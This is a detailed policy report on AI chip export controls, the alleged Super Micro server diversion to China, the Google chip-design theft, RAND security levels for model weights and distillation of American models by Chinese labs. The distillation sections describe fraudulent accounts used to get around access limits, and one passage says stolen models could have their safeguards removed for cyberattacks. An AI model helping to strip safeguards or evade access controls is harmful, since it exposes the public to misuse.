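Concentration also makes AI easier to monitor. Data centres are much easier to see than software, and the largest take years to build. In January 2026, Elon Musk claimed that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but Epoch's satellite image showed cooling for only 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The groups that sued over the turbines believed there were 33, the state regulator confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Horinger shows that outsiders can make a useful estimate even in a country that discloses little.

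On the same assumptions as before, a country would need about 330,000 H100-equivalents for a 100-day training run of 10^27 FLOP. That would take around 270 megawatts with GB200s, or nearly 700 megawatts at Horinger's efficiency, and either would be hard to hide. Training in 8-bit format halves the power, and a year-long run needs just over a quarter of the chips. A run the size of GPT-4's would need less than six megawatts, too little to detect from space. Inspection can therefore cover frontier training runs, but not runs that reproduce the frontier capabilities of a few years earlier.

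Satellites also can't show what the chips are doing. A data centre running chatbots looks the same as one training a new model, and inspectors would need access to the site or its records to tell them apart. An agreement to pause AI development, like the one Gan modelled, would depend on that access.

Measures that protect sites from attack will make them harder to check. Observers can learn less from an underground hall than from a row of cooling towers, although the hall still has to release its heat somewhere. Data Center Map has withheld the site's location from its *Stargate UAE* page since the war, and it now restricts addresses and coordinates in several Middle Eastern countries.

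Governments can also use chips as a means of control, because they are physical goods that a few companies make. The UAE's yearly allowance lets Washington stop supplying chips if G42 breaks its promises, though recovering those already delivered would be harder. Renting chips remotely weakens this control. ChinaTalk recommends requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, and the Institute for Progress wants tighter limits on Chinese access to foreign clouds.

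Larger investments help inspectors by moving frontier training into bigger, more visible sites, but they also add more places to watch. Epoch's database misses about 54% of the world's AI compute. If it missed the same share at the end of 2026, the missing compute would be almost 29 million H100-equivalents, more than the world's total a year earlier.

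## The Super Micro case: restricted chips reaching China

The United States can use chips as a means of control only if the chips stay with their declared buyers. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California maker of AI servers, with chip diversion, which means sending controlled chips to a buyer or country other than the one declared. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers went to China while inspectors counted fake servers in a warehouse.

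### What the rules restrict

Export controls require a government licence to sell certain technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on AI chips and began limiting their sale to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that complied, and BIS tightened the limits a year later.

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or 30% of an H100's, need an export licence, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 also need one if their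 performance is high enough relative to their area. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that without this second test, a buyer could get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips.

The 2023 rules also covered much of the Middle East and Central Asia, and companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 that the rules apply to these companies outside China, according to Quartz (2026). But other companies in Singapore and Malaysia could still buy chips without a licence. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences worldwide, and that May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

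The US government charges a 25% fee on the H200 sales to China that Trump announced in December 2025. BIS used to deny licences for such sales by default but now decides case by case. The seller has to show that the exports won't reduce the supply available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Eligible chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100, qualifies, but Nvidia's newer B200 doesn't because it is about 2.5 times as fast.

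### The rule of November 2026

BIS's latest rule, released on November 16, 2026, took effect three days later. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and meets reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also sets new terms for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved organisations. Whether Stargate UAE can use that exception will depend on which of its partners the government has approved.

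The bigger change affects renting, since a supplier now needs a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the earlier assumptions for a 100-day training run, 750 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. The limit applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so a Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones. That would be more useful for serving customers than for training a large model.

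The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or posts, an exemption that will be hard to police without access to the data centre. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, and that it had supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access. Chinese companies also had time to prepare. Four days before the release, Reuters reported that they were trying to secure capacity abroad, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

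### What prosecutors allege

The alleged Super Micro scheme used the older gap, licence-free sales to Southeast Asian buyers. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the scheme as follows.

1. Brokers found customers in China. The defendants then had a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, order the servers in its own name.
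2. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then on to Company-1.
3. A shipping company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
4. The defendants and Company-1's executives produced false records showing that Company-1 was using the servers itself.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" of servers went to China over the whole scheme, but they give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers were allegedly shipped there. News reports often describe the full $2.5 billion as diverted, a figure prosecutors have not given. Press reports describe Company-1 as based in Thailand and Alibaba as the final recipient, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending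 AI chips to China*. Alibaba denies receiving the servers.

The three defendants are in very different legal positions.

| Defendant | Role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Co-founder of Super Micro, senior vice president and board member when charged | Pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026. Free on a $5 million bond and due in court on May 3, 2027 |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | General manager of the Taiwan office | A fugitive, whom prosecutors believe to be in Taiwan |
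| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside broker | Pleaded guilty to four counts in autumn 2026. Sentencing set for September 8, 2027 |

Sun admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not establish Liaw's or Chang's guilt. It could still matter at a trial, because the plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

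Super Micro is not a defendant. In August 2026, after an independent review, the company said its current senior management had not known of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. The statement covers only current management, so it excludes Liaw, who was a senior vice president and director until the charges.

### How the fakes passed inspection

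Super Micro's compliance staff noticed that Company-1 was buying a lot, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. They also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its orders.

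During an audit in August 2025, Super Micro's team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and that the real machines were already in China. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker allegedly loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas.

At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, $2.5 billion buys enough equipment for about 96 megawatts, so Company-1 should have had roughly enough space to nearly fill one of the eight buildings at Abilene. A lease for such a building is easy to forge, but the cooling equipment and the electricity bill are much harder to fake. An auditor who had asked to see the building running would have learned more than one who counted boxes in storage. The storage should also have been a warning,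 because companies don't normally buy servers this expensive and leave them in a warehouse.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose both the chips they import and the power they use, which should make the two easier to compare.

### Turning $300 million into a number of chips

In a smaller case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles on October 1, 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million of Nvidia servers to buyers in China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. He is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, and none of the charges has been proven. Court cases usually give sums of money like this one, so analysts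 have to convert them into numbers of chips.

The indictment cites one order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. A packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but an alleged co-conspirator later emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about $35,000 per chip, so $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips.

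Besides eight chips per server, that count assumes that $300 million is what Lui paid for the servers. If it is what his customers paid, and he charged them 20% more than he paid, the count falls to about 7,100. The count also assumes that every server contained H100s, although prosecutors say Lui also exported older A100s. If half the money went on A100 servers at half the price of H100 servers, he would have shipped about 12,800 chips, but with the computing power of only about 7,700 H100s, assuming that one H100 matches two to three A100s.

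The Super Micro servers contained H100s, H200s and B200s in unknown proportions. If they were all H100s or H200s at Lui's price, $2.5 billion would have bought about 71,000 H100-equivalents. If they were all B200s at the price Epoch AI estimates for Blackwell equipment, about $21,500 per H100-equivalent, it would have bought about 116,000. At the same prices, $510 million would have bought 14,500 to 24,000. As a rough check, the audit's 2,107 servers would hold about 17,000 chips at eight chips each.

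### How much has reached China

If the allegations are true, the known cases give a minimum for the number of restricted chips that have reached China. Besides Super Micro and Lui, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty to smuggling. He paid $53 million for chips, and about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. At Lui's price, that is about 1,400 H100s. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Of those servers, 74 allegedly entered China, and they would hold the equivalent of about 1,500 H100s.

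Together, these cases total between 26,000 and 35,000 H100-equivalents if only $510 million worth of Super Micro's servers were diverted, and between 82,000 and 127,000 if all $2.5 billion worth were.

One unresolved case could more than double either total. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. At the same prices, that amount would buy 136,000 to 223,000 H100-equivalents. The US Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed in late November 2026 for allegedly diverting chips, which the company denies. No court has ruled on how many of its chips, if any, went to China.

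If every Megaspeed and Company-1 chip went to China, the total would reach about 350,000 H100-equivalents. The range is therefore roughly 1% to 10% of the 3.6 million that the Institute for Progress estimates will be in China at the end of 2026. The true amount could be higher, because prosecutors can charge only the schemes they find.

Legal sales could have been much larger. Between December 2025 and May 2026, American companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). The approved chips were Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs, each at least as powerful as an H100, so the approvals covered more than seven times as much computing power as Company-1 could have bought.

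But few of those chips arrived. By May, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July, a Commerce official said shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments. Smuggling may therefore have brought a larger number of advanced American chips into China than the H200 licences have.

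Domestic production is harder to measure. A July 2025 estimate assumed that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would make about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors that year, the same as in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Each 910C combines two such processors and has about 76% of an H100's speed, so 200,000 processors would make 100,000 910Cs, equal to about 76,000 H100s. That is close to the lower figure for everything Company-1 bought. But the estimate looks too low for later years, because the roughly 105,000 910Cs at Huawei's Horinger site alone would have needed 210,000 processors. Huawei may have produced more than expected or used processors it had in stock.

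### What the chips could train or serve

The next table applies the earlier training formula to each quantity, assuming one developer used all the chips on a single 100-day run. For comparison, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Training compute over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Lui's alleged exports | 8,500 | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Super Micro, $510 million | 14,500–24,000 | 4–7 × 10^25 FLOP |
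| Super Micro, $2.5 billion | 71,000–116,000 | 2–4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Megaspeed's purchases | 136,000–223,000 | 4–7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| H200 and MI325X licences | At least 880,000 | At least 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP |

Lui's chips alone could have trained a model the size of GPT-4. All of Company-1's chips could have trained one with 10 to 18 times as much compute, but only if a single developer had them all in one place. Smuggled chips may be scattered among many buyers, and they come without the manufacturer's normal support.

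The chips Company-1 bought would be useful for serving customers even if they were scattered. OpenAI's fleet averaged about 1.07 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and about half of that served users. Company-1's purchases equal 13% to 22% of that half.

The earlier method for turning a compute advantage into a lead in months also shows how far such chips would shorten China's delay. If time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, the time saved is:

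months saved = 12 × 0.454 × log₁₀(1 + added compute ÷ existing compute)

All of Company-1's servers would save about two days if they were spread evenly over the 3.6 million H100-equivalents in China, and the approved licences would save a little over two weeks. These gains are small because the chips add little to the total, but an even spread is unlikely. If diversion doubled the training compute of one leading Chinese lab, that lab would gain about seven weeks, or three months if horizons grew at their slower pre-2024 rate. A few weeks is a noticeable part of the 6.5 months by which the best Chinese models trail American ones. The real gain may be larger, because the formula leaves out the extra experiments a lab could run.

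### Are Nvidia's checks good enough?

Jensen Huang said for years that there was no evidence of chips being smuggled to China, and once pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly 1.8 tonnes and won't fit in a pocket or backpack. The Super Micro indictment describes shipment by ordinary freight, so the weight was no obstacle. According to The Tech Portal, Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, after reports linking him to a former Megaspeed executive.

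In its defence, Nvidia says it cut off sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, 17 months before the government blacklisted that company. In the Super Micro case, the server maker dealt with the buyer, and prosecutors say insiders deceived its compliance team. It would be hard for a chip supplier one step further back to catch that. But Nvidia earns the same from a chip wherever it ends up, and it lobbied against the November rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. At the end of November, it announced a new compliance officer who will report to its chief executive and board.

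Critics also blame Commerce. Chris McGuire, whose comparison of Huawei and Nvidia was discussed earlier, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. The committee's figures support that share, since Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the 879,000 approved chips. Commerce responds that its January rule added significant national security requirements. The administration is also divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of resisting tougher restrictions, according to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026), while Trump said Lutnick wanted to avoid damaging relations with China. BIS's announcement credited the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

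### Do the controls help Huawei?

The main argument for selling H200s is that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Trump said the sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). The argument could be right over many years, because a chipmaker with guaranteed customers can fund new designs, and developers who have to use Huawei's chips will improve the software for them.

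In the short term, the argument works only if Huawei has chips left to sell. It can't fill its existing orders, so an H200 sold to Alibaba in 2026 would mostly have added to China's compute without replacing a Huawei chip. The applications for 3.4 million chips also suggest that demand far exceeded Huawei's supply.

John Moolenaar, who chairs a House of Representatives panel on China, has proposed a compromise limit on chip speed that would rise over time and stay just above what China can make in volume. The H200 might nearly qualify by peak speed, since it is only about a third faster than Huawei's 910C. But a limit on the speed of each chip doesn't restrict how many a buyer can import. A cap on total computing power would address that more directly.

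### Locating chips after the sale

US authorities have reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips. These can help investigators find smuggling routes, unless smugglers discover the trackers and leave them behind.

Proposals for built-in location checks rely on the speed of light instead. A trusted server sends a message that only the genuine chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than ten milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server there, and smugglers could delay that reply but not speed it up.

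Such a check would have exposed the replicas in Company-1's warehouse, because they contained no working chips to respond. But chips in storage or on a closed network can't respond either, so the owner would have to connect them regularly, and somebody would have to investigate every missed response. The check also works only if nobody can copy the secret key inside each chip. And it would not stop remote access, since a chip in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would correctly report its location.

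Investigators have generally acted long after the chips were shipped. Lui's alleged shipments ended in 2024, two years before his arrest, and authorities investigated Megaspeed for over two years before blacklisting it. Agents have sometimes acted in time, stopping 32 chips in Atlanta in the Hsu investigation. In a related case, they seized more than $30 million of equipment the day after an undercover agent watched workers relabelling it.

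BIS must now review licence applications for five more countries. The November rule spreads the work by making exporters collect evidence of how foreign data centres check their customers. If a data centre won't provide it, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about any restricted use. This takes few government resources and gives honest suppliers a reason to ask questions. It would do much less to stop a scheme like the one alleged at Super Micro, where a co-founder allegedly helped to get around compliance staff who were asking the right questions.

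## Theft and copying of chip designs and models

Smugglers have to move physical chips across borders, but a thief can copy a chip design or a trained model while the owner keeps the original and may not notice. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, a 100-day training run on one gigawatt costs about $2.3 billion and produces a file of model weights. Labs rarely disclose the size of their best models, but a model with two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up four terabytes and fit on one large hard disk.

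Larger investments make model files more valuable but not much harder to copy. Developers usually use extra training compute to increase model size and the amount of training text by about the same factor, so 100 times the compute produces a file only about ten times as large.

| What leaks | What the receiver gains | What the receiver still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Designs and methods | Knowledge it can apply to many later chips or models | Factories or compute, data, and engineers who can use the knowledge |
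| Model weights | A finished model it can run and modify | Chips to run it, and the methods and compute to build a successor |
| Model outputs | Examples for training its own model to imitate some abilities | A capable model of its own, compute, and access to the original |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says that methods can be worth more than any single model, because whoever obtains them can use them in every later generation of models. But someone who can't afford the training run can do little with a training recipe except sell it.

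### The Google files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's TPU chips, its systems built from graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips as one supercomputer.

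While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own, Zhisuan. In November 2023, he circulated a document promising to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The next month, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

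In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of such knowledge or intent and threw out those seven counts in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The timing probably hurt the prosecution, because the charges covered the period when Ding copied the files, and he applied to a Chinese government talent programme only months later.

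On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, more than the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He also ordered Ding to pay over $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Mint reports the fine as $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports it as $2,500. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts.

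In October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money, but MiraclePlus denies this, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

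There is no public evidence that the files helped anyone build anything. *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell them. His lawyers also say Zhisuan is defunct. A Chinese company with the chip designs would still have needed a factory to make the chips, and China is already short of manufacturing capacity and memory. The coordination software might have been more useful, because a developer with weaker chips has to link more of them. The files describe Google's technology from 2022 and 2023, so they lose value as newer chips replace the old ones.

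Ding had legitimate access to Google's network, a typical problem in protecting designs and methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 specialists about 44 ways AI methods could leak. The specialists rated risks involving people, such as careless conversations and weak staff procedures, as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

### Security levels for model weights

Model weights are easier to protect than methods because they are a single large file. In a 2024 report for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security for weights, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

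| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
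| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years, with up to $1 billion |

Even level 5 security is not guaranteed to stop such operations. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) say only that it "could plausibly thwart" them. They published the first version of a detailed standard for level 5 only in May 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the White House to coordinate two to three years of work across government so that labs could reach level 5 if they needed to.

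Labs don't publicly state which RAND security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Some details of their security are public. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced measures aimed mainly at non-state attackers. These measures were not required to stop sophisticated insiders. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had started blocking outgoing internet connections by default and keeping some of its technology on offline computers. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends higher RAND levels for more dangerous models, but it doesn't rate the company's current security. Aschenbrenner pointed out that in 2024 the company had put itself at level 0 on an earlier scale.

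Because model weights are large files, labs can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves a data centre. At one gigabit per second, four terabytes take about nine hours to transfer. At one megabit per second, they take about a year, which gives the lab time to notice and probably to replace the model. Such limits are harder to apply to machines that serve customers, because they must send out a lot of data anyway. Labs can also keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them. Some weights have been stored on researchers' own computers, but the FAR.AI speaker expects labs to increasingly keep them inside data centres.

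No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. The best-known leak of weights was in 2023, when someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had given researchers access to it. Meta had intended to share that model widely, so the leak is weak evidence of how well labs protect their most valuable files.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI object when competitors use it on their models without permission.

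Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says Chinese labs used fraudulent accounts and resellers to get around this. The table adds two later accusations. The Alibaba figures come from an Anthropic letter to two senators, reported by Euronext. The OpenAI figure comes from IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

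| Accuser | Accused | When | Accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Part of about 24,000 | Over 150,000 |
| Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Disclosed February 2026 | Part of about 24,000 | Over 3.4 million |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Part of about 24,000 | Over 13 million |
| Anthropic | Operators linked to Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million |
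| OpenAI | People linked to Moonshot AI | From July 2026 | Over 15,000 users, only some of them linked to Moonshot | Not given |

OpenAI told a U.S. House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. On September 8, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

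Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed reported Anthropic's February claims. Alibaba had not commented on the June letter when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked. Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder", according to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. In September, China threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation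 attacks*.

Outsiders can't check most of the accusations. Anthropic says it traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it has not published the underlying records. Both American labs also have a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors. The evidence that the practice is widespread in China is stronger. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation of American models had spread from universities into industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*. The documents show that developers openly use the outputs of American models, but not how much the best Chinese models depend on them.

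### How much capability the answers carry

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to what a lab learned. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba case contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 58 billion tokens, or 0.15% of the largest disclosed training sets. The text would cost about $1.4 million at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens.

Training on that text would also be cheap. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use. A model that uses 32 billion weights at a time would need:

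6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 5.8 × 10^10 ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, and 100 H100s could do it in about four days.

The text is valuable despite its small quantity because it can be used in post-training, where a few good examples can have a large effect. According to Anthropic, the three labs targeted coding, software tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which helps a developer run reinforcement learning on its own chips. Grading can help improve a model even when the grader supplies none of the answers the model learns from.

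But the calculation leaves out most of the work. The receiver must first build a model good enough to learn from the examples, and reinforcement learning takes much more compute than copying answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported spending on V3 covered only the final training run, not earlier research, and that analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The Straits Times reports that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

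Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, since labs need chips to do it at scale. This is right about building and improving the model, but less convincing for the copying itself, which even a modest smuggled shipment of chips could support. The chip rules don't cover unauthorised distillation, according to Fortune (2026), although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions for cases that amount to theft.

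Anthropic says new safeguards have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and that it often bans their accounts within two hours. IBTimes UK reports that, according to The Information's sources, DeepSeek and Moonshot responded by turning to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but notes that no public technical evidence confirms this. If the sources are right, a single lab's defences mostly drive distillers to its competitors. Comparing how fast Chinese models improve before and after all the American labs have similar defences would give better evidence of distillation's value than counting exchanges.

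### How long a lead survives a leak

Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models, so these models show what is available without theft. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The Institute for Progress estimate of 6.5 months for Chinese models in 2026 is a useful but rough update, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Both estimates could be too low, since a model trained to imitate another may do better on familiar tests than on new work, and labs use their newest models internally before releasing them.

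A leak mainly brings forward the date when others reach a given capability and has little effect on when the first lab reaches it. By the formula used earlier for smuggled chips, a tenfold gain in effective compute saves about 5.4 months at the recent growth rate of time horizons.

Better algorithms have multiplied effective compute by about three each year. A lab that obtained a year of a competitor's algorithmic progress that it lacked would save 2.6 months at the recent rate of progress, or five months at the slower pre-2024 rate. Aschenbrenner thought secret methods could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute, which would save 5 to 11 months at the recent rate. A saving at the top of that range would more than close the present gap, but only if the receiver could apply the methods immediately and on the same scale.

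Stolen weights would close the gap in one step, and a lack of compute would then reopen it. The Institute for Progress puts America's advantage in training compute at about 16-fold. In Gan's model, a lab with a sixteenth of the compute does research a quarter as fast. If both sides started from the same stolen model, the thief would fall 6.5 months behind again after:

6.5 ÷ (1 − ¼) ≈ 8.7 months

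This probably overstates how quickly the lead would return. If compute mattered that much, Chinese labs should already be falling further behind each year, but the estimates of the gap don't clearly show that. Published research, distillation and their own discoveries presumably help them keep up. A second theft would also close the gap again.

Even nine months could matter a great deal if the stolen model could do AI research, as Aschenbrenner warned. But with fewer chips, the thief would run fewer copies of the model and fewer experiments.

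A shortage of compute offers much less protection against misuse. A four-terabyte model would need the memory of about 50 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. At the price in the Lui indictment, those chips would cost about $1.8 million. With one copy, a criminal group could remove the model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks, even though it could not serve millions of customers. Anthropic similarly argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, especially once someone publishes their weights.

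Copying could also slow the investments that create the lead. If competitors can offer similar abilities within months, developers have less time to earn back the cost of a training run. Fortune raised this concern about Anthropic's share sale, though finance professor Jay Ritter thought the Alibaba accusation might also help Anthropic by making it look strategically important. The threat does not seem to have put investors off, since Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in November.

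### What secrecy costs

Protecting methods from theft by capable states would change how researchers work. The main tool is compartmentalisation, letting people see only the information they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the highest levels of security might also require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. A researcher who can't see a colleague's failed experiment may repeat it, and strict vetting would probably exclude some talented foreigners. Labs would also publish less, which would slow research elsewhere, including work on safety. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, spread through the field because Google published it in 2017.

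Secrecy also makes outside oversight harder. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about why its research had sped up, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Hiding a model's reasoning from customers makes distillation harder, but it also stops independent researchers from using that reasoning to look for deception or dangerous plans. Compartmentalisation can also make oversight harder inside a company if fewer employees know enough to recognise a problem.

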